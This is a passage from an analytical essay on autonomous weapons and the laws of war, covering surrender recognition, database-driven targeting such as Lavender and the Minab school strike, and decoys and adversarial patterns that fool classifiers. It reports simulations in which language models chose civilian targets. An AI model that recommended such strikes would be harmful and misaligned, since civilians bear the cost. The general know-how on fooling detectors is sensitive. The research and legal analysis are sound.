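Detectors and soldiers will always make some errors, so some researchers argue that a machine need only comply with the law better than people do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argues that a robot need not protect itself when identification is uncertain, can use better sensors and combine information faster, and does not become angry or afraid. It could also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment,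 in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites the Vincennes as an example.

Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17 per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. These answers concern attitudes and abuse, so they don't show how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters.

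Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, then both at the University of Copenhagen, come closer to addressing identification in *Beyond the Ban*. They describe an incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers fired on women and girls cutting grass, killing one and injuring four, all between six and seventeen years old. Insurgents had previously attacked Americans in the area. The soldiers mistook sickles for guns, and took the group for men because they saw no headscarves, which the women were using to carry the grass. Trabucco and Heller also cite experiments showing that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

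Their statistics are less useful for the comparison because they are shares of losses, not error rates. They attribute nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification, and 27 of the 35 losses of American armoured vehicles in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. The second share is high partly because only eight vehicles were lost in other ways. An error rate would also require counting the encounters in which soldiers correctly held their fire. There are many of these, since a patrol may pass hundreds of civilians a day without shooting at any of them. A detector that flagged 3 per cent of passers-by for attack would do far worse.

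The machine figure they cite has a similar gap. A doorway security scanner is said to identify weapons with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. If that means it wrongly flags 5 per cent of unarmed people, and one visitor in a thousand carries a weapon, about 98 per cent of its alarms would be false.

Trabucco and Heller treat the matter as unsettled and call for research in six steps: list the mental tasks that a legal rule requires, measure how well machines perform them, project how machines will improve, measure soldiers on the same tasks, find out whether soldiers can improve, and identify the situations in which each does better. They think machines will eventually do better in at least some situations, and that banning them even then would mean preferring more deaths merely because people did the killing.

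Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, doubts that human and machine error rates can be compared cleanly. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that there are no adequate statistics on human targeting errors and no agreement on how many machine errors would be acceptable. People and machines also increasingly work together, so a mistake may begin with a programmer's assumption and pass through software to a hurried officer. Bo adds that a classifier's output is not the judgement in context that the law requires.

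The lack of data is a strong objection to the claim that machines are already better, but armies could collect data to compare them with soldiers. They could show soldiers and software the same recorded encounters and count both kinds of error, although a recording would not reproduce a soldier's fear. They should also test soldiers who use the software as an aid, since an army could choose that combination instead of an autonomous weapon.

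Human performance can improve as well. Trabucco and Heller expect soldiers' cognitive limits to persist, but procedures can compensate for some of them. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations, for example by establishing what normal civilian activity looked like before acting. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that such measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the mission. A machine that outperforms badly briefed soldiers may therefore lose that advantage when soldiers are briefed properly.

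The number of mistaken deaths also depends on how often a weapon is used. If a weapon made half as many errors per encounter as soldiers do, but an army used it in ten times as many encounters because it was cheap, it would kill five times as many people by mistake.

Arkin's position is more cautious than the slogan that machines need only perform better than soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he says that better performance might create a moral requirement to use such machines, but he expects them to achieve it only in narrow situations and "not soon and not easily". Progress in AI since then has weakened his prediction about timing more than the restriction to narrow situations. He also supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards.

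## When a target surrenders, is wounded or otherwise changes status

Even if a classifier labels a soldier correctly, the strike can still hit someone the law protects, because he may surrender before the munition reaches him. The error rates in the previous section don't include such cases, because they only measure whether the label was correct when the sensor recorded him.

Objects can also change status, such as a filling station when an army starts or stops using its fuel. But people can change status within seconds, and sometimes by choice.

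### Who is out of the fight

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers a person who

- is in the enemy's power, for example as a prisoner;
- "clearly expresses an intention to surrender"; or
- is unconscious, or so badly wounded or sick that he cannot defend himself.

A soldier who is hors de combat (out of the fight) loses his protection from attack if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. A wound alone does not give him this protection, so a soldier with a shattered leg who keeps firing remains a lawful target.

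The article protects people whom the attacker recognises as out of the fight and those who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. A soldier who shoots a man with his hands up therefore has no excuse if he failed to look when a reasonable soldier would have. With an autonomous weapon, nobody may be watching the target, and it is harder to say whose view of the circumstances counts.

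Article 40 forbids *denial of quarter*, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read "in the enemy's power". Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argued that soldiers facing far superior machines are already in the machines' power, so armies should not target them. Nathan Wood rejects such a broad reading in a 2026 article, arguing that an unarmed man can still kill and that anyone who is neither detained nor incapacitated can choose to go on fighting. The narrower reading fits more easily with the rest of the law, which has never required an army to refrain from attacking because it has better weapons.

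### The argument from stable classification

The ICRC holds that users must judge every strike when they activate the weapon, which would require a target's legal classification to stay correct until impact. A submerged enemy submarine will probably still be a military objective the next day, but an infantryman may be captured or wounded within an hour.

The ICRC doubts that any target profile could cover all the ways people show they are out of the fight. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's line to get treatment, which can look like an advance. No sign of surrender is universally accepted either. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. In the ICRC's main example, one soldier is laying down his rifle before raising his hands, and another is about to shoulder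 his rifle and fire. A sensor might record much the same movement from both.

That example is most convincing for a single image. Software that analyses video could often tell the two men apart by waiting, because two seconds later one has empty hands and the other is aiming. Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise, because waiting may reveal nothing. A soldier lying motionless in the grass could be asleep, which makes him a lawful target, or unconscious, which makes him protected.

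The ICRC also argues that an anti-personnel weapon that cannot recognise clear surrender or helplessness may violate the ban on denying quarter, depending on how an army uses it. It worries most about swarms, because later drones would strike people earlier ones had already wounded.

### Wood's reply

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood points out that Article 41 requires the person surrendering to make his intention clear, so his enemies do not have to guess at it. Soldiers can lay down their arms and raise their hands, hoist a white flag or call out. A ship can lower its flag, and an aircraft can waggle its wings. A man who shouts "I surrender" while still shooting remains a lawful target. Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands and discarded weapons. For the wounded, he relies on his comparison with pilots, whom the law does not expect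 to see every injury.

The comparison with pilots suits some weapons better than others. A jet strafing a trench is gone in seconds, but a small quadcopter may hover ten metres from a man, where its camera can record much of what an infantryman would see. By Wood's own reasoning, its user should then have to spare anyone an infantryman would recognise as wounded.

Wood also accepts a limit that brings him close to the ICRC's position. A weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would break the ban on denying quarter, so he concludes that autonomous weapons arguably need some minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless the way the weapons are used already protects those people. For example, a weapon that strikes only once cannot return to kill the soldiers it has wounded.

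### Sparrow's tight and long leashes

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) argues that raised hands are only part of a surrender. The person must also intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, intend the enemy to perceive this, and intend to make it so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. The signs vary between countries and types of unit, so observers must infer the intention from context. They must also consider whether the surrender is feigned (discussed in a later section). Wood's point about clear expression partly answers this, but context can affect what is clear, since a man walking forward with a white shirt in his hand may be surrendering or carrying laundry.

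Sparrow leaves open how reliably a machine must recognize surrender. It might have to match what soldiers actually achieve, match soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or come close to perfection. He thinks people who judge weapons by the number of deaths should accept the first standard, while those who believe that each surrendering soldier has a right not to be attacked should demand at least the second.

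He also considers ways around the problem:

- **Ask a person before every strike.** This works only with a radio link, and the weapon would no longer be autonomous.
- **Attack only people who are firing.** They have clearly not surrendered, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting whenever the weapon was near, and they could do so lawfully.
- **Issue surrender beacons**, which would send an agreed radio signal. Ships, aircraft and tanks could carry them, but insurgents and many infantry units would not. If the beacon were the only valid signal, a soldier who had lost his could not surrender to the machine.
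- **Use the weapon only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise.** Tank crews who surrender usually turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle.

Sparrow prefers the last of these. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* makes a similar case for air combat, where crews can leave the fight only by bailing out. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) is closer to the beacons, since it proposes machine-readable protective signs for medical units and wounded soldiers. It also suggests that software should look for people actively fighting and exclude everyone else. That would protect unconscious soldiers without the software having to diagnose them, but it would also protect soldiers who are only asleep.

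If none of these measures is enough, Sparrow thinks much depends on how long the weapon operates after launch and how freely it chooses targets. A torpedo on a "tight leash" may run for up to 40 minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in that time, the ship's destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime. A weapon on a "long leash" might roam for weeks and strike targets that no person has looked at. One objection is that estimating a low overall risk may not count as taking reasonable precautions towards the particular person the weapon strikes. Sparrow admits he has not made up his mind.

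Giving weapons wide autonomy also raises the question of whether the ban on denying quarter requires armies to preserve the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to remove it on purpose. On the second reading, a commander could fill a valley with drones that cannot recognise surrender, as long as he did not intend to remove that opportunity, which would defeat much of the ban's purpose.

### What a delay does to a classification

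A simple model shows why the length of the leash matters. Suppose that enemy soldiers surrender or become incapacitated at a constant rate *r* per minute. The chance that a given soldier is still fighting after *t* minutes is e^(−*rt*), so the chance that his classification is out of date is

1 − e^(−*rt*)

With an invented rate of 0.02, or about one soldier in fifty each minute, the results are:

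| Age of the classification | Chance that it is out of date |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |
| 1 minute | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 18% |
| 1 hour | 70% |

In real fighting the rate would vary, and it would probably jump after a first strike, when some survivors are badly wounded and others decide to surrender. If it rose to 0.5 per minute, also an invented figure, a classification only ten seconds old would be wrong 8 per cent of the time.

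Sparrow notes that the danger does not grow in proportion to time, because captors eventually take surrendered soldiers away. If people collect the surrendered and wounded at a rate *c*, higher than *r*, and no new soldiers arrive, the surrendered and wounded level off at a share *r*/*c* of those present. With *r* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.1, that share never exceeds 20 per cent. But where drones make it too dangerous to fetch anyone, *c* is close to zero and the share keeps rising.

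The model also helps show where the ICRC and Wood disagree. If a weapon recognises surrender and incapacity well, *t* is the time since it last checked the target, perhaps a fraction of a second. If it cannot recognise them at all, *t* is the time since a person last checked, which may have been before the weapon was activated. Most weapons would fall in between. If a weapon recognised nine in ten people who had surrendered or were incapacitated, then among 100 soldiers it encountered after ten minutes, about 18 would be in that group, and it would attack about two of them.

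### How well machines recognise surrender

No army or laboratory seems to have published how often a machine correctly recognises surrender. As evidence that machines can do it, Wood cites two reports from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns, which he says "are claimed" to demand surrender and recognise several signs of it. He gives no error rates. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* objects that critics treat reliability as one simple measure when it depends on the context and the user. That is a good reason to test a weapon in several settings, but it does not make up for the missing results.

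The closest published research concerns rescue. In 2021 Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi reported about 99 per cent accuracy for software that recognises ten gestures and actions from a drone, including a signal to get the drone's attention. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, argues that the figure is unreliable. The data came from only six people, and the researchers apparently divided it between training and testing by sample rather than by person, so the software was probably tested on people who were also in its training data. A targeting system would have to recognise gestures by enemy soldiers who were not in its training data.

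Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, tested software meant to help medics tell from a distance who is hurt. They used a drone to film healthy cadets acting out arm and head injuries, limping, collapsing, crawling and running. The software identified the action correctly in 71.4 per cent of cases from video alone, and in 85.7 per cent when it also had readings from sensors on the cadets' bodies. An attacker would not have such readings from enemy soldiers.

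Those two figures equal five sevenths and six sevenths, and nearly all the other accuracies in the study are also multiples of one seventh. The test may therefore have used as few as seven clips, in which case the sensors improved the result by one clip. The labels would also cause problems in a weapon, because Ahmad and colleagues class crawling as an uninjured action, although a man with a broken leg may be able to move only by crawling.

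Computer vision has improved greatly since Sparrow wrote that recognising surrender might stay difficult for decades. A current system could probably recognise the surrender of a man standing in daylight with both arms raised. It is less clear whether it would recognise the surrender of a man who stumbles out of a smoking dugout with one usable arm and a rifle still slung across his back. An army could test this by using the weapon's own camera to film actors who do not appear in the training data. If the system recognised 300 independent surrenders without a miss, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

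### Surrenders to drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have surrendered to uncrewed machines many times. Most accounts come from Ukrainian units, officials and manufacturers.

Surrenders to flying drones became common after a well-known case in 2022, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*. Ukraine set up the "I Want to Live" programme, through which a soldier could arrange a time by text message, wait for a drone and follow it with his hands up. Software could manage much of this without an operator, because the place, time and signal are agreed beforehand. The arrangement works rather like a surrender beacon, but it does not help someone who decides to surrender during an attack.

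Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that Russian soldiers surrendered during a robot attack in the Kharkiv region in July 2025. Flying drones and explosive ground robots had struck the soldiers' position. As another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the survivors declared that they were surrendering, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). RBC-Ukraine adds that drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines. A robot without an operator would have had to understand the declaration and abandon its attack at the last moment.

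In January 2026, three soldiers surrendered near Lyman to a Droid TW-7.62, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun. Its maker, DevDroid, released a video in which they approach one by one, take off their gear and lie down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the machine autonomous, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes it as remotely piloted. Both descriptions may be partly right, since Futurism reports that the robot uses AI to identify targets, and an operator could still control the robot. A second drone appeared to be watching the soldiers.

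To handle that scene alone, the robot would have needed to distinguish a man unfastening his body armour from one reaching for a grenade. It would also have needed to keep the man on the ground classified as surrendered while it dealt with the two still walking towards it.

Soldiers do not always know that they are facing a machine. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a Ukrainian instructor describes how a group of Russian soldiers near Huliaipole heard a machine gun close by and surrendered without realising that it was mounted on a robot. People in that position may call out or wave, believing that a human gunner is present. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise these signals even though they were not adapted to its sensors.

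Machines can also stay in place for much longer than a torpedo runs. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes an armed robot that defended a crossroads for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Drones sent targeting data to a remote operator, who could check each target before firing. If an autonomous weapon had defended the crossroads after a single activation, its user would have had to judge on the first day whether people arriving six weeks later would be lawful targets.

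The number of surrenders is uncertain. The Lowy Institute cites Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that more than 100 Russians surrendered thanks to uncrewed systems during the winter. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had taken a position by themselves and that its defenders had surrendered, but he did not say where. 404 Media suggests that he may have meant an operation north of Kharkiv in December 2025. The brigade involved told the *Wall Street Journal* that it found Russian corpses there, and the newspaper did not report any surrender.

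Even an accurate count would not show how often attempts to surrender to a machine fail, because armies have good reason to publish videos of prisoners and much less reason to publish videos in which a pilot fails to notice a raised hand.

A machine that recognises a surrender must also respond to it. Sparrow warns that if no troops can come to take the prisoners, the prisoners may eventually be entitled to rejoin the fight, and armies might then distrust every surrender to a machine. In Kharkiv, the Ukrainians used drones to escort the prisoners. DevDroid's research director says that Russians have surrendered to its machines "multiple times", according to DroneXL (2026), yet Charter 97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* reports that the manufacturer had not expected this. Human operators could improvise a response, but the designers of an autonomous weapon would have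 to plan one in advance.

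## When status is inferred from records and patterns of behaviour

A camera can detect a soldier raising his hands, but an insurgent asleep at home may look like any civilian, and a house that the enemy uses as a headquarters may look like the houses around it. Armies therefore infer the status of such targets from records. Analysts use phone data, contacts, past movements, informers and old satellite pictures to produce a database entry, for example that a man belongs to an armed group or that a building is part of a naval base. The weapon, which can be an ordinary bomb, then only has to reach the man's phone or the building's coordinates. Software that builds or ranks these entries is a decision-support system as long as people still approve the strikes.

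The law allows attackers to use records, which are often better evidence than a picture when a person's continuous combat function depends on months of activity. But an error in a record remains until somebody checks it, whereas a system that misclassifies a hoe as a rifle in one camera frame may classify it correctly in the next.

### How a record comes to name the wrong target

Phone records do not show who takes a direct part in hostilities. Analysts therefore start with a list of people they already believe to be fighters, and software looks for others with similar habits, such as changing phones often or belonging to the same chat groups. The software learns whatever the people on the list have in common. If a fifth of them are clerks and ambulance drivers who work for the armed group's civil administration, a program that reproduced the list's labels perfectly would score 100 per cent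 when tested against those labels, yet about a fifth of the new names it produced might also be such civilian workers. Other innocent people may also fit the pattern, because a journalist or a cousin may call fighters every week, or a phone may have a new owner.

The software's scores need a cut-off, which commanders can move. Take an invented district with 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters:

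| Cut-off score | Fighters listed | Others listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 800 | 100 | 11% |
| 80 | 1,200 | 600 | 33% |
| 70 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 63% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 adds 900 names, and 500 of them are wrong. Lowering it again to 70 adds 2,200 names, of which 1,900 are wrong. If an army measured its error rate with the cut-off at 90 and then lowered the cut-off because it was running out of targets, the old error rate would be far too low for the added names.

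Entries also go out of date, and a missile aimed at listed coordinates will hit whatever is there when it arrives. The previous section dealt with soldiers whose status changes within minutes. Buildings change use more slowly, over years, but a list can be very old. If 1 per cent of the sites on a list of 1,000 changed use each year and nobody rechecked them, about 86 entries would be out of date after nine years.

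### Signature strikes

The United States attacked people based on patterns of behaviour long before the present generation of AI. From about 2008 the CIA carried out *signature strikes* in Pakistan, killing people whose behaviour matched a pattern it associated with militants, even though it did not know their names. The government never published the full list of patterns. Reported examples include training at a suspected camp and travelling in an armed convoy, though in Pakistan's tribal areas a local elder could also travel with armed guards.

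The way officials counted the dead made it hard to learn how often they had wrongly judged people to be combatants from patterns of behaviour. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

In January 2015, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The mistake became public because the victims were foreigners. President Barack Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe no civilians were there. The hostages had stayed out of sight, so longer surveillance might not have revealed them.

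Documents that Edward Snowden leaked and *The Intercept* published in 2015 describe an early attempt to automate part of this work. A National Security Agency program called SKYNET scored mobile-phone users in Pakistan on how closely their travel and calling habits resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. One of its highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job was to travel to interview militants. He denied belonging to any militant group. The slides gave a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent for one version of the program, which would have flagged about 99,000 innocent people among the 55 million users in the data. No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a strike.

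### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the article, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the military knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. They also said they often spent only about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

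If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The military reportedly estimated this rate by checking a random sample of several hundred names, which is enough to be accurate to within a few percentage points. The greater uncertainty comes from the check's criterion, which was affiliation with Hamas. Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and rescue workers. Under the law, however, what matters is whether a person fights, so the share of people on the list who were not lawful targets could have been well above a tenth.

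The article's sources also described the other weaknesses. The number of people marked changed with the cut-off, and at times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers. Some people shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. A separate program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, but the bomb could fall hours later, when he might have left and his family was still inside.

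Checking that the target was a man could catch only one kind of mistake. It would have removed a woman who was using a militant's old phone, but not a male police officer or a male cousin with the same name. (The section after next deals with how well people check a machine's suggestions in general.)

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition. The military therefore accepts that such a database existed, and the dispute is about what it did and how officers used it.

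Other sources support part of the +972 article's account. In a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that started from known Hamas members and looked for similar people. He said people made the final decisions. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The +972 article had also described this limit for strikes on junior militants.

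In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The Israeli military disputed the figures. Even if accurate, they don't give an error rate for Lavender, because the deaths include people killed beside a target as well as people mistaken for one. No outside body seems to have tested the system, and the reported 10 per cent error rate and 20-second reviews still rest on unnamed officers' accounts.

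### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts are higher, including one above 170 in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

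American databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the school was one of more than 30 with the same name, set up for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of commercial satellite images, in which walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

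One American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly produced coordinates from the old record without comparing it with current images. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account that the Pentagon's target-development platform itself contained such warnings.

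A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission said that US forces had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. It found no evidence of military use of the school and called the failure to update the intelligence reckless. The intelligence about the commander is compatible with the stale record, since planners could have placed him in a building they wrongly took for part of the base. They would then have been wrong about both the building and his presence in it.

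### What part Maven played

AI's role in the strike is disputed. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied on it too heavily. The Minab entry went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The system cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, although Torpey notes that it is unclear why.

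That is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which the targeting platform had warnings and officials ignored them. The two accounts may concern different programs, or different users of the same one. The difference affects the remedy, because a new alert would help people who wrongly assumed the software had checked the record, but not people who were already dismissing alerts to save time.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't show that the company had promised one before the war.

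Earlier accounts blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who said that human analysts had missed the changes in the images or had failed to enter what they knew in the targeting database. Human reviewers would also have looked at the target in the day or two before the strike, and could have asked for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel if they had noticed an anomaly. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

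Reports also differ about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. No public evidence shows that Claude handled the Minab entry.

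The accounts that blame people and those that blame Maven all start with a stale record that people had created and failed to correct, so the target did not originate with the software. A slower process would not necessarily have caught the mistake, because the record had gone uncorrected for years before there was any urgency. Maven could still have made matters worse by moving the entry quickly from the database to a strike list, where its inclusion among the recommendations may have suggested that it had been checked. Staff cuts had also removed people who might have checked again. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team in the department reviewed the site before the launch.

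Pentagon investigators began work in March and, according to Bloomberg's sources, had all but finished their report months before September, but the Pentagon had still not published it by 26 November. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran and later said that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk comes from failing to check the results afterwards, more than from whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without such checks, he argues, militaries can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse.

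### Language models as target advisers

Armies are also exploring language models for tasks beyond summarising documents, such as proposing targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three widely available models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in that role. The models acted for rival nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions, choosing actions from a fixed list over many turns. Drinkall counted how often they targeted civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses, and gave the strikes a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm the models would tolerate.

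Every model chose some civilian objects, with breach rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Mean simulated casualty value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17.6 |

Across the models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A model that seems restrained in a single-turn test may therefore tolerate more harm as a simulated crisis goes on.

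*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 136 written scenarios drawn from real fighting since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Experts in military law annotated each scenario. The legal part tests nine models in situations where a tactically attractive action may be unlawful, for example because the enemy is using human shields or has placed a command post beside a protected building. The compliance score is the number of lawful recommendations divided by the number of times a legal constraint applied.

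Scores ranged from 31 to 92 per cent. The large commercial models did best, while small models designed to run on equipment in the field did worst, giving answers that broke the law in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Compressing models to fit such equipment also reduced performance sharply. An army that wanted a model to work without a radio link might therefore end up with one that breaks the law more often. Removing information from the scenarios also reduced performance sharply, while asking models to reason step by step reduced violations.

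These percentages aren't forecasts of how often a model would recommend a crime in war. Li and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so even 92 per cent does not mean that 8 per cent of ordinary recommendations would be unlawful. Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave, or to measure models against objectively correct answers. It would help to know how experienced officers do on the same scenarios.

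Written scenarios are least informative about the kind of error that killed the children in Minab, because they test whether a model responds lawfully to the description of the target it is given. Li and colleagues also test models with missing or contradictory reports, which is closer to real intelligence work. But the Minab entry was neither visibly incomplete nor contradictory, since the analyst's note was in another system. A model that obeyed the law perfectly could have read "Revolutionary Guard facility" and recommended the strike. A more useful test would give models old records and access to current images and public websites, then measure how often they discovered that a base had become a school.

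Testing of newer models has been limited. The multiple-choice test of military rules by Johns and colleagues, described earlier, included GPT-5 Mini, which scored 94.3 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 93.1. The much older Claude 3 Haiku scored 93.3, so the test barely separates one generation from the next. A high score also does not guarantee lawful targeting, since GPT-4o scored 95.4 per cent and still chose some civilian objects in Drinkall's simulations. No published targeting simulation seems to cover the most capable models of late 2026, which could do much better than GPT-4o or fail in ways these tests were not designed to find.

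## Deceiving the classifier: decoys, patterns and false signs of protection

Most of the errors described so far were accidents. The photographer in Baghdad was not trying to look like a man with a rocket launcher, and nobody had disguised the school in Minab. But armies also try to cause each other's errors. If a weapon may fire only at things with a certain property, the opposing army has a reason to hide that property, fake it, or make someone else appear to have it.

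An opponent who learns which condition permits an attack can work out what to hide or imitate. If drones attack armed men, fighters can carry their rifles in sacks or set up dummies holding wooden ones. Armies keep target profiles secret partly for this reason, but an enemy may recover them from wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists did with the Zaporizhzhia drone.

| Aim | Example | Who gains | Who may be harmed |
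|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a real target | A net over a tank | The tank's crew | The attacker's troops, who still face the tank |
| Make a worthless object look like a target | A wooden rocket launcher | The side that built it, because the enemy wastes a missile | People who live near the decoy |
| Make a protected person or object look like a target | Market bags with a pattern that software classes as rifles | A side that wants to waste or discredit the enemy's weapons | The people carrying the bags |

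Soldiers can also hide by looking like medics or civilians. This endangers real medics and civilians, because the enemy may stop trusting the signs that protect them.

### Decoys in Ukraine

A simple decoy requires no knowledge of the enemy's software. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Ukrainian officials said the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had filmed the copies and relayed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, so the decoys probably deceived people rather than an autonomous weapon.

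Russia mixes cheap unarmed drones with its armed ones. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed drones made up more than half of those then flying at Ukraine. Shooting one down breaks no rule but uses up ammunition. Russian crews have also laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

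Decoys reduce the share of apparent targets that are real. If an army has 20 launchers and 60 convincing copies, a detector that recognises the shape perfectly will still be right only one time in four. The harm depends on where the copies stand, because a missile that would be wasted on a decoy in an empty field may hit residents if the decoy is beside a block of flats.

### How a pattern changes a score

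Other deceptions exploit the way classifiers work. A detector's score combines many small pieces of evidence, such as edges, colours and textures. Training sets the weight of each piece to best separate the classes in the training images, so some features that people would consider irrelevant also affect the score. Anyone with a copy of the detector can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score.

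Take a much simplified detector that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, between 0 and 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If someone shifts every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

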